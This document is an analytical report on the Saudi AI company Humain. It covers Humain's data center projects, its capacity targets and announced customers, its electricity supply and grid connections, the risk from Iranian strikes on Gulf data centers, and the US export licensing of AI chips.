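| AMD and Cisco cluster | Undisclosed | Running |
| First Riyadh and Dammam sites | Up to 100 MW each | Construction began in 2025; opening unconfirmed |
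| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW | Under construction; opening expected in 2028 |
| Al Moammar contract | 250 MW | Contractor hired |
| center3 venture, first part | 16.2 MW | Contractors hired |
| Al-Saad | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
| AMD and Cisco venture, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Announced for the second half of 2027 |
| Together AI data center | 250 MW | Announced, without a date |
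| xAI data center | 500 MW or more | Framework agreement |
| Large campus | 6,000 MW | Early planning |

Humain launched its Nvidia cloud at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, around the start of September 2026. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. The AMD cluster, which belongs to a joint venture of Humain, the chip designer AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, is also serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Neither outlet gives the current size of the cluster it describes. The AMD venture was supposed to start with 100 MW, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, but its cluster is probably smaller than that, since Humain would likely have publicized one that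 large.

Some of Humain's computers are in other companies' buildings. The contractor Al Moammar won a SAR 51.2 million ($13.7 million) order in October 2025 to house an AI cluster for Humain, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). A larger hosting contract followed in June 2026. Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* put its value at more than 30% of Al Moammar's 2025 revenue, which implies at least $100 million. A running cluster therefore does not prove that Humain has finished a data center of its own.

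The sites due to open first are in Riyadh and Dammam. Amin said in August 2025 that construction had begun and that both would open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). Saudi Compute, an unofficial website, lists the openings in its timeline but seems to be repeating the plan. Opening both sites at full size would have increased the national total by more than two-fifths, and Humain would surely have announced that. They are more likely to be late or only partly open.

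Al Moammar also has Humain's largest known construction contract. The original was worth about $501 million and allowed 12 months for the work, according to Zawya. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the two companies raised the planned capacity from 50 to 250 MW and the contract's value to more than SAR 8.76 billion ($2.34 billion). The new value is about seven times Al Moammar's revenue for 2025. The company was already expanding other data centers, so the schedule could slip if it can't manage so much work at once.

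Humain's partner center3 has built nearly half of Saudi Arabia's data centers. Its experience should help, but the construction contract that MEED reported in October covers only about 6% of the venture's 250 MW first phase.

At Oxagon, the industrial city in NEOM, Humain and DataVolt have started building 100 MW of data center capacity and expect it to be available in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). It is part of a 360 MW first phase, and DataVolt plans 1.5 GW in all. Nanda told Martin that DataVolt will sell all of the 1.5 GW abroad, so Saudi ministries and companies would use little of it.

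Humain had not yet chosen a builder for Al-Saad in Riyadh when MEED reported the tender in October. A month earlier, Humain had picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor is working on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which normally means helping with the design before agreeing on a final price.

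The Al Moammar, center3 and Oxagon projects add up to 366 MW under contract or construction. The Riyadh and Dammam sites would bring that to 566 MW if Humain builds both at full size.

### Which project is the 250 MW?

Four plans match the January figure: the first phase of the center3 venture, the enlarged Al Moammar contract, the next phase with AMD and Cisco, and a data center planned with Together AI. Together AI is an American company that rents out computing power and runs open-source AI models for customers.

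Judging by the dates, center3 is the most likely candidate. Humain and stc announced their 250 MW first phase in December 2025, a month before Davos. Al Moammar's contract was still for 50 MW in January, and the AMD and Together AI figures were announced around the start of September.

The match with center3 isn't perfect, however. In January, Infra described the capacity as "HUMAIN's development" and referred to data centers in the plural, which suggests several sites rather than one joint venture. The projects Humain had under way at the time add up to exactly 250 MW, with 100 MW in Riyadh, 100 MW in Dammam and 50 MW with Al Moammar, but with such round numbers this could easily be a coincidence.

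The later announcements may also describe the same buildings, in which case adding the three plans up to 750 MW would count one project three times. Al Moammar is a builder, AMD supplies chips and Together AI brings customers, so a single 250 MW data center could involve all three. Humain announced the plans within about a week of each other.

Most likely, the framework's 250 MW was a limit on how much capacity Infra would consider financing, and Humain could choose the sites later. The 25 MW in November's GPU loan does not match any of the projects in the table either.

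How far along the plan is depends on which project Infra meant. If it meant the Al Moammar site, Humain already has a builder, and $1.2 billion would cover about half of the contract price. If it meant the center3 venture, Humain and stc still have to place most of the construction orders.

### Targets that have grown

Humain's target for 2030 rose from the 1.9 GW that Hancock reported in September 2026 to 3 GW in November. Earlier that year, Amin had told Martin that Humain was not expanding its plans, but that he would "absolutely accelerate" if "His Royal Highness" asked, presumably meaning the crown prince.

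Part of the increase may come from a change in what Humain counts. If 1.9 GW was the IT load and 3 GW is total power, cooling and other overheads could account for much of the difference. At Infra's efficiency target of 1.4, data centers with 1.9 GW of IT load would draw about 2.7 GW. Humain may also have added sites that came with Aramco's investment, or it may plan to build more.

Humain's new target equals the 3 GW that the Saudi communications ministry hopes the whole country will have by 2030. Other companies already operate much of today's capacity and are building more, so if Humain reaches its target, the country will exceed the ministry's target, unless the two figures measure different things.

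Either target would require much faster construction. According to Hancock, national capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly 90 MW a year. To reach 3 GW by the end of 2030, Humain alone would have to add more than 700 MW a year, about eight times that pace. The 366 MW that Humain and its partners have under contract or construction is 12% of the new target and 19% of the old one.

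### The customers and what they have signed

Amin says Humain has sold all its capacity, but the deals it has announced are mostly preliminary. The last column of the table lists any known financial links between each customer and Humain, its owners or the Saudi state.

| Customer | Capacity | Legal status | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW or more; 50 MW first | Framework agreement | Humain invested $3 billion in it |
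| Together AI | 250 MW | Announced partnership; terms undisclosed | Aramco's venture arm led its last funding round |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to 50 MW by 2028 | Announced collaboration; terms undisclosed | None reported |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework | None reported |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | Subject to final agreement | Unknown |
| Humain's own cloud | 20 MW, plus 14 MW of earlier chips | The 20 MW is subject to final agreement | Humain itself |
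| Ministry of Commerce | Undisclosed | Already a user; contract undisclosed | Saudi state |
| Aramco | Undisclosed | No public contract | Owns 49% of Humain |

**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, signed a framework agreement with Humain in November 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Musk said the first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). There seems to have been no public news of construction since.

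xAI may also need the site less than it did. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, has agreed to pay Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use xAI's data centers, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. A company that can rent out so much computing power is not obviously short of it. On the other hand, the rent may encourage Musk to build more data centers, including in Saudi Arabia.

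**Together AI.** Together AI's announcement gave no site or opening date for the 250 MW data center, but it forecast more than $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in the partnership's first year. If all of that came from 250 MW of Nvidia's GB300 chips in constant use, each GPU would have to earn about $5 an hour, almost twice the break-even price that Data Gravity calculated. That may be possible, since a company can charge more for running AI models than for renting out bare chips, but Together AI would have to find many customers very quickly.

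**Amazon Web Services (AWS).** In November 2025 Amazon (2025) announced plans with Humain for up to 150,000 AI chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone". In September 2026 the two companies specified a capacity of up to 50 MW by 2028, according to MCIT's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). That is enough to power only about 24,000 GB300 chips. The AI Zone will also use Amazon's Trainium chips, which could change that number, but 50 MW still looks more like a first phase than the whole plan.

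It is also unclear whether Amazon will pay Humain for the capacity. The ministry describes the two companies as jointly offering it to customers, so Amazon may be more a sales partner than a tenant. Amazon is separately investing $5.3 billion in its own group of Saudi data centers, which it planned to open in December 2026. That investment should not count as demand for Humain's sites.

**Nebius**, an AI cloud company, would take up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon under a preliminary framework, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. NEOM announced the framework on October 21, 2026 (Baxtel, 2026). The deal might satisfy the customer test that Nexithon Technologies attributes to Infra, but it falls short of Alvarez & Marsal's 60% minimum for an anchor customer, and Nebius can probably still withdraw.

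**The unnamed American customer.** Humain's October plan for up to 84 MW of Nvidia computing involves about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relayed a breakdown from The National:

- Humain would begin installing 14 MW of B300 chips, about 6,000 GPUs, in the last quarter of 2026.
- The American customer would get 50 MW of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, with a target date of June 2027.
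- Humain's own cloud would get 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips in July or August 2027.

Both Vera Rubin projects were still subject to final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW was additional to its earlier plans, and some of it probably isn't. The 14 MW and 20 MW add up to 34 MW, close to the 35 MW that Humain had already planned for its cloud by mid-2027. The American customer could also be xAI or Amazon, since each already had a 50 MW phase planned in Saudi Arabia. In that case, the companies in the table would want 850 MW, not 900 MW.

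The 27,000 GPUs are also a small part of what Humain has announced with Nvidia. The companies' November 2025 plan was for up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

Humain also has smaller and less definite deals. It will host models from the AI developer Reflection AI, but the two are only exploring whether Reflection will buy computing power, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). The French AI developer Mistral (2026) announced a "strategic collaboration" with Humain in August. Middle East AI News reports that the software company Adobe has moved AI work to Humain computers with Qualcomm chips. Adobe's current use is stronger evidence than a framework for future use, although it may involve little capacity.

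Humain needs some of its computing for its own models and chatbot. Aramco is an obvious customer because it has large engineering and data-processing needs, but how much capacity it will use is not public. Aramco's purchases would bring Humain real income if Aramco would otherwise have rented the same computing elsewhere. If Aramco bought more than it needed in order to support Humain, the money would be closer to another investment by an owner.

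### Is the demand there?

The best evidence of demand is the computing already in use. Humain puts utilization of its Nvidia cluster above 90%, and Middle East AI News reports that every Humain cluster so far has opened with large customer agreements in place. The AMD venture, announced in November 2025, had a working cluster less than a year later, so Humain does sometimes carry out its preliminary plans. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX show how much AI developers will pay for computing when they need it.

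Use of Humain's small clusters is limited evidence of demand for the larger capacity it plans. A single ministry can fill a cluster of a few megawatts, and Humain has not published how much of the 90% utilization comes from its own work. Filling 250 MW would take many such users or one very large one.

Amin's statements are also hard to interpret. In August 2025 he told Semafor that Humain had sold out its existing data centers and those under construction. The xAI framework came three months later, and the Nebius framework more than a year later. These deals may involve capacity that Humain had not started building by then. But the Oxagon site was under construction by the end of August 2026. When Amin told Martin in September that his entire capacity was sold, Nebius had not signed even a preliminary agreement for its half. Either another customer had already reserved that space and later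 gave it up, or Amin was not counting Oxagon, or he uses "sold" to include deals still under negotiation.

The financial links also matter, but they do not make the demand fake. Humain put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion funding round (Fortune, 2026), which gives it a reason to want xAI's business but no control over where xAI builds. Aramco's venture arm led an $800 million round for Together AI in July 2026. If Together AI spent all $800 million on renting computers from Humain, that would cover less than two months of the revenue the partnership expects. Most of that revenue would have to come from Together AI's own customers, who do not have to use Saudi data centers.

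Excluding xAI and Together AI, the announced deals with outside companies total 150 MW, with 50 MW each for Amazon, Nebius and the unnamed American customer. That is 60% of 250 MW, just enough to meet Alvarez & Marsal's standard. But the three customers are at different sites, and none has a publicly confirmed contract to pay. Humain's reported borrowing against customer contracts suggests it may have signed some privately.

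On this evidence, Humain can probably find customers for its first few tens of megawatts, and 250 MW is plausible if the preliminary deals become final. The 3 GW target depends on customers that are not yet publicly known. The earliest test should be the agreement with the unnamed American company, which Humain needs to finalize in time to have 50 MW running by June 2027.

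## Electricity supply and the risk of war

Running 250 MW of AI computing around the clock would use about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, close to 1% of Saudi Arabia's consumption in 2024. The country can probably generate that much, but the government estimates that fully connecting a new site to the grid can take up to 30 months. The risk from the war is harder to price. Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, although press accounts do not mention a hit on one in Saudi Arabia.

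### Getting a connection

A developer first asks the national utility, Saudi Energy, for a specific amount of power at a specific site. The utility's engineers then check whether the nearby lines can carry the load. A site of 100 MW or more normally needs its own high-voltage substation to lower the voltage for use in the buildings, and it may also need new transmission lines. The electricity regulator and the Ministry of Energy set the rules on access, prices and reliability.

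Around the start of September 2026, Saudi Energy's transmission company agreed to connect Humain's planned AI data centers at Saad in east Riyadh to the grid, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية للطاقة توقّع 3 اتفاقيات لدعم مراكز البيانات* (2026) ("Saudi Energy signs 3 agreements to support data centers"). This is presumably the Al-Saad site that Humain put out to tender.

It is less clear who pays when a new data center requires the utility to strengthen the wider network. Greenberg Traurig advises developers and lenders to settle this for each project. Humain evidently pays for some of the work, since it is borrowing up to SAR 1.4 billion from Infra for substations and lines. The law firm warns that other electricity users could bear part of the cost if the expected customers never arrive. It also advises developers to find out whose supply the utility would cut first in a shortage,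 and whether it would compensate them.

### The government's offer

In its August 2026 brochure, MCIT offers investors 12.8 GW of available power across the grid, a full connection in less than 27 to 30 months, and tariffs fixed for 15 years. It also offers temporary power so construction can start immediately, with a listed figure of six months that is probably the time needed to arrange it. Temporary power can run cranes and site offices, but the ministry does not suggest that it could run a GPU data hall.

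A site with 250 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.4 would draw 350 MW, less than 3% of the 12.8 GW. Humain's whole 3 GW target would take about a third if it refers to IT load. But Al-Kinani (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* that data centers may require another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030. If 12.8 GW were spare at all hours, the country would hardly need new power stations for them. The ministry may be counting plants still under construction, or capacity that is spare in winter but not on summer afternoons, when air conditioning raises demand.

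The ministry's figures support Alvarez & Marsal's view that the power connection, rather than construction, determines when a data center can open. The ministry advertises 10 to 24 months for permits, contracts and coordination of contractors, which is shorter than the wait for a full connection. A developer that started both processes at the same time could be left with finished halls but no permanent power for several months.

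Such a wait is expensive if the chips have already arrived. If the $6.5 billion of chips and networking for 250 MW were written off evenly over five years, they would lose about $325 million of value in three idle months, almost as much as the full grid loan.

Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, thinks Saudi Arabia can supply AI data centers with power faster than the United States can, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026). His company sells power equipment, so it has an interest in encouraging such projects. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, reports that American developers wait one to three years on average, and sometimes more than seven in Northern Virginia. A 30-month wait is therefore ordinary by American standards, and Saudi Arabia's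 advantage is over the most crowded American locations.

The national grid is also expanding. Alshehri and colleagues cite plans to lengthen its transmission lines from about 96,500 km in 2024 to 160,000 km by 2030, and to increase its substations from 1,235 to 1,650. In early December, MEED's *Saudi Energy signs 3,000MW high-voltage link deal* (2026) reported a contract for a new link between the Eastern and Central regions, which should help bring power to Riyadh. But this work needs transformers, and buyers now wait more than two years for the largest ones.

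If the ministry counts the connection time from the date Humain signed the Al-Saad agreement, the site would have its full connection between December 2028 and March 2029. Humain may have applied earlier, and a first phase could open on a smaller connection. But its unnamed American customer expects 50 MW by June 2027, so Humain will have to put those chips at a site that already has power or is far along in getting it.

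### The electricity bill for 250 MW

The yearly bill follows from three steps:

1. At a PUE of 1.4, 250 MW of IT load draws 350 MW from the grid.
2. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 3.07 TWh.
3. At 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, the cloud computing tariff, the electricity costs SAR 552 million, or $147 million.

Alshehri and colleagues estimate that all of Saudi Arabia's data centers used about 2.8 TWh of electricity in 2024. The calculation assumes that the computers always run at full load. At 80% load, the electricity bill would be about $118 million.

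The Council of Ministers approved the 18-halala rate for licensed public cloud operators several years ago, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* reported. It is uncertain whether Humain will pay this rate. Alshehri and colleagues used it only because it was public, and noted in December 2025 that the government had not yet decided the tariff for AI data centers. The ministry offers to fix a rate for 15 years, but its brochure does not give the rate.

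Saudi Energy will raise other rates on January 1, 2027. Industrial users will pay 23 halalas, up from 20, and large commercial users 35, up from 32. Al-Eqtisadiah's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026) ("21 halalas for household electricity and a riyal for water in Saudi Arabia from January 1") lists the new prices, and the old ones are in the tariff list of Marafiq, a utility that serves two industrial cities. The new list has no cloud computing rate, so that rate may stay the same, rise later or disappear.

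| Tariff | Halalas per kWh | Yearly bill for 250 MW of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 18 | $147 million |
| Industrial, 2026 | 20 | $164 million |
| Industrial, from January 2027 | 23 | $188 million |
| Commercial, from January 2027 | 35 | $286 million |

Humain would also have to qualify for the cloud rate. According to *Request Electrical Tariff*, a page from the communications regulator, CST, an operator must have separate meters and accounts for its cloud business and an annual load factor of at least 80%, meaning that its average consumption must be at least 80% of its peak. An AI data center with plenty of customers can meet the load factor requirement, but a half-empty one might not if its electricity use varies a lot.

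The regulator also requires electricity, priced before the discount, to exceed 20% of operating costs. Humain could fail this test if the regulator counts the write-off of its expensive chips as an operating cost. If Humain writes off $1.3 billion of chips a year, for example, electricity at the 2026 commercial rate would make up only about 17% of the total, even before staff and maintenance are included. If the regulator leaves out the write-off, Humain should pass easily.

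A company that fails the separate test for heavy electricity users can pay more than the standard rate. In 2025 the utility, then called Saudi Electricity Company, added 2 halalas per kilowatt-hour for industrial and commercial firms that did not qualify, according to its *SEC Calls on Establishments to Apply for the Intensive Electricity Consumption Tariff* (2025). For 250 MW, a 2-halala increase would add about $16 million a year.

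These differences have a limited effect on total cost, because electricity at the cloud rate would be only 5% to 8% of the yearly cost of owning and running 250 MW of AI capacity. Alshehri and colleagues found that doubling the electricity price raised the cost of computing by roughly 10%. Their model assumed capital costs of $10 million per MW, about a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, so the effect should be smaller at a site full of new GPUs. How much customers use the site matters far more. In the same model, computing cost almost seven times as much at a tenth of full load as it did near steady use.

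### What the desert heat adds

Existing Saudi data centers have an average PUE of 1.5, against about 1.1 for AI data centers in cool climates, according to Alshehri and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from cooling. At Infra's target of 1.4, Humain would need 75 MW more than an operator with the same computers in a cool country, and would pay about $32 million a year for the extra power at the cloud rate. At the Saudi average of 1.5, it would need 100 MW more and pay $42 million a year for it.

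A PUE is a yearly average, but cooling uses the most power on the hottest afternoons, when demand in the rest of the country also peaks. The grid connection therefore has to be larger than the average would require. Under a draft rule from the Saudi Energy Efficiency Center, described by Al-Saffar (2026) in *15 ميغاواط فأكثر.. اشتراطات جديدة لكفاءة الطاقة في مراكز البيانات* ("15 megawatts and up: new energy efficiency requirements for data centers"), sites with a load of 15 MW or more would have a year to adopt an energy management system.

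### Fuel and water

Saudi Arabia generated 58% of its electricity from gas and 41% from oil in 2022, according to Alshehri and colleagues. The government wants renewables to supply half by 2030. Running 250 MW of AI computing would emit about 1.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year with the 2022 mix and about 0.6 million with the 2030 target mix. Greenberg Traurig expects gas to provide the steady supply that large data centers need, with solar and wind alongside it.

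Burning oil for this purpose would be costly for the state. A power station gets roughly 600 kilowatt-hours from a barrel, so at $100 a barrel, the price for part of 2026, the fuel alone is worth about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the cloud tariff. The government would bear that cost as lost export income, and it would not show up in Humain's accounts.

Water is a smaller expense. If Humain removed all the computers' heat by evaporating water, it would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 9,000 cubic meters a day for 250 MW. That is around 0.15% of the ministry's advertised treated-water capacity of 6 million cubic meters a day. At the new non-residential price of SAR 8 per cubic meter, the water would cost about $7 million a year. Closed cooling systems use much less water but generally need more electricity in hot weather.

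A secure water supply is a bigger concern than the price of water because Saudi Arabia depends heavily on desalination. Egypt Independent noted in its coverage of the war that attacks on desalination plants could leave data centers short of cooling water.

### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The outages disrupted banking, payments and other services (Kahn, 2026).

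Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The March attack disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region at once. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* described another reported strike around April 1, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region, including Microsoft and Google. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reported that in July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. A spokesperson for the Guards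 called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy."

Iran singled out American companies, which are the customers Humain most wants. A contract with Amazon or xAI would reassure a lender about income, but it could also make the data center a more likely target. Riyadh and Oxagon, which is on the Red Sea, get some protection from being farther from Iran than the Gulf coast is, but both are within range of Iranian missiles.

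### Insurance, shipping and finance

Insurers do not seem to have published what they now charge to cover Gulf data centers. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. Even at a low rate, such as 0.5% of a site's value per year, war cover for $9.5 billion of buildings and chips would cost $47.5 million a year, about a third of the electricity bill.

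Owners can also protect the buildings. Integrated Security Systems told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers add about 5% to 7% to the cost. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has a financial interest in the estimate. At that rate, protecting the buildings for 250 MW would add $140 million to $245 million.

The Next Web reported that the Strait of Hormuz was still closed nearly three months after the first strikes. Ships must pass through it to reach Dammam, where Humain has one of its first sites. Heavy equipment such as transformers and generators normally travels by sea, but Humain could land it at a Red Sea port and truck it across the country, and chips are light enough to send by air. Humain does not seem to have disclosed any delays or extra freight costs.

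Lenders' terms are also private, so the best evidence is about investors' willingness to commit. Gary Wojtaszek, chief executive of Pure Data Center Group, said his company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that by September local investors were undeterred but international ones were split, with some preferring to wait.

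Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the big American cloud companies to spread their capacity across more regions. Without their long-term commitments, he said, the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

These risks strengthen the case for Infra's loans, because a state lender is most useful when foreign investors hesitate. Infra signed with Humain nine months after the war began. But Alsallom wants private investors to follow, and the war gives them a reason to hold back however well Infra structures its loans.

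Contracts may also protect lenders less than they seem to. Greenberg Traurig notes that parties to a Saudi project must decide whether physical disruption counts as force majeure, an event that excuses a party from its obligations. If a missile strike allowed a customer to stop paying, even a take-or-pay contract would not protect the lender from the loss.

### Has Humain kept to its timetable?

Humain told Bloomberg in early September 2026 that its plans remained on track despite the war, as Hancock reported. The statement gives little information about individual sites, because Humain's targets were for 2030 and 2034 and would be difficult to miss as early as 2026.

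There is good evidence that work continued. Humain issued a tender for the infrastructure of its 6 GW campus in May, three months into the war, and started building at Oxagon with DataVolt, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*. It also enlarged its contract with Al Moammar and opened its Nvidia cloud. Foreign companies kept making commitments too. Amazon announced its 50 MW of capacity with Humain after its data centers were attacked, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open in November.

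The main evidence on the other side is that Humain has still not confirmed the opening of its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, which were due by the end of June 2026. Unless it opened them without announcing it, Humain has missed the only deadline that outsiders can check so far.

The war may not have caused the delay. Alshehri and colleagues report an earlier plan for Humain's first 50 MW to start running in late 2025. If that capacity was part of the same project, the schedule had begun to slip before drones first reached the Gulf.

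## American chips and export licenses

The US government has announced only one export approval for Humain, covering the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Those chips would use about 75 MW, three times the capacity in Infra's GPU loan but less than a third of the 250 MW in the January framework. Humain therefore appears to need further US approval for most of its plans. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 also gives Humain a strong reason to turn away large Chinese customers.

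### Why a Saudi data center needs American permission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American technology can be exported. It assigns each type of product a classification number, such as 3A090 for powerful AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. These categories include Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's current AI chips.

Shipping the chips from outside the United States doesn't avoid American export rules. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept this provision's worldwide scope (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

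The destination then determines whether the seller needs a license. In July 2026, BIS was enforcing the license requirement for three country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which BIS created out of concern about missile technology, not AI. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Sellers also need a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates.

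The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer, normally applies for the license and identifies the buyer and final users. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. An American customer that wants to install its own chips in one of Humain's buildings would normally need a license too, because the chips would be going to Saudi Arabia.

### From the May 2025 agreements to the first chips

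Humain was founded just as the US government changed its approach to chip exports. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a quota of computing power for most countries, including Saudi Arabia. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs per country, or twice that for a country that made commitments to the US government. On May 13, 2025, the day President Trump reached Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

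American and Gulf parties signed multibillion-dollar AI agreements during that trip, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain still needed export approval and waited another six months for it. The Commerce Department announced the approval on November 19, 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting the United States, according to Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

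Humain and its Emirati rival G42 may each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain's share would probably have exceeded the abandoned rule's basic quota for all of Saudi Arabia, because that quota of 50,000 GPUs was based on much less powerful chips than the GB300.

The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. People familiar with the decision would not describe them either (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). The best clue comes from the UAE, where companies have adopted programs for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion, which is the movement of chips to users the US government has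 not approved. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects these programs to shape US requirements for other companies in the region (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Humain probably has to control access to its buildings, account for its chips and report on who uses them.

There is no public record of a specific Humain license granted or pending in 2026, but the Commerce Department does not usually publish individual licenses. The AMD and Nvidia clusters already running in Saudi Arabia indicate that at least some American chips have arrived. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the AMD cluster uses MI355X chips. Humain has not disclosed how much of its allowance it has used.

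### How far 35,000 chips would go

At the earlier estimate of 450 to 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, the allowance would supply enough chips for 73 to 78 MW of IT load. The table compares the allowance with Humain's plans.

| Plan | GPUs | Compared with the 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Infra's GPU loan, 25 MW | 11,300 to 12,000 | About a third |
| October 2026 Nvidia plan, 84 MW | About 27,000, mostly a newer model | About three-quarters by number, more by computing power |
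| January framework, 250 MW | 113,000 to 120,000 | More than three times |
| Nvidia plan of November 2025 | Up to 600,000 | 17 times |
| Humain's 2030 target as of September 2026, 1.9 GW | 855,000 to 912,000 | About 25 times |

The chips for the 25 MW covered by the GPU loan would fit well within Humain's export allowance if the company had used little of it beforehand. For the full 250 MW, Humain would need approval for roughly 80,000 more GPUs, unless its customers obtained export licenses for their own.

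The department may have been counting modules rather than individual GPUs. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two GPUs with a CPU. An allowance of 35,000 modules would amount to 70,000 GPUs, enough for about 150 MW, which would still leave Humain well short of 250 MW.

Newer chips may use up the allowance faster. The limit is the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, which Hawkins describes in terms of computing power, so a more powerful chip should count as more than one GB300. About 21,000 of the GPUs in the October plan are Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin model. If each counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s, the October plan alone would exceed the limit. Humain may therefore need another license before its unnamed American customer can start using 50 MW in June 2027, unless Humain already has one or the customer gets its own.

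The plan for up to 600,000 GPUs is harder to compare because Humain and Nvidia intended some for data centers in the United States, which need no export license. They did not announce how many would go to each country. If half went to Saudi Arabia, Humain would need permission for 300,000, almost nine times its announced allowance. If all 600,000 were GB300s, they would require about 1.3 GW of IT load, far more than Humain and its partners have under construction.

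Amin has said that an agreement between the two governments gives Humain all the chips it needs. The publicly announced approval covers enough chips for Humain's first few tens of megawatts. Beyond that, he is either relying on approvals that neither government has announced or expecting Washington to grant more.

### The status that the UAE has and Saudi Arabia lacks

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from group D:4 and added it to A:5, a group of countries that the United States trusts with more of its sensitive technology. The UAE was the first Arab country to receive this status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The status normally lets companies export a range of sensitive goods to a country without applying for a license each time.

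BIS limited this benefit, however. AI chips can enter the UAE without a license only if the recipient and every end user appear on an approved list. The list includes:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- certain American companies and their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Apple and xAI.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identified the companies. G42 and Core42 must reapply to stay on the list unless they "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define that phrase. It could mean moving their headquarters, selling a majority of their shares to Americans, or both.

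Saudi Arabia still lacked A:5 status on September 9, 2026, when Hancock reported on Humain's search for investors. There has been no public sign of an upgrade since.

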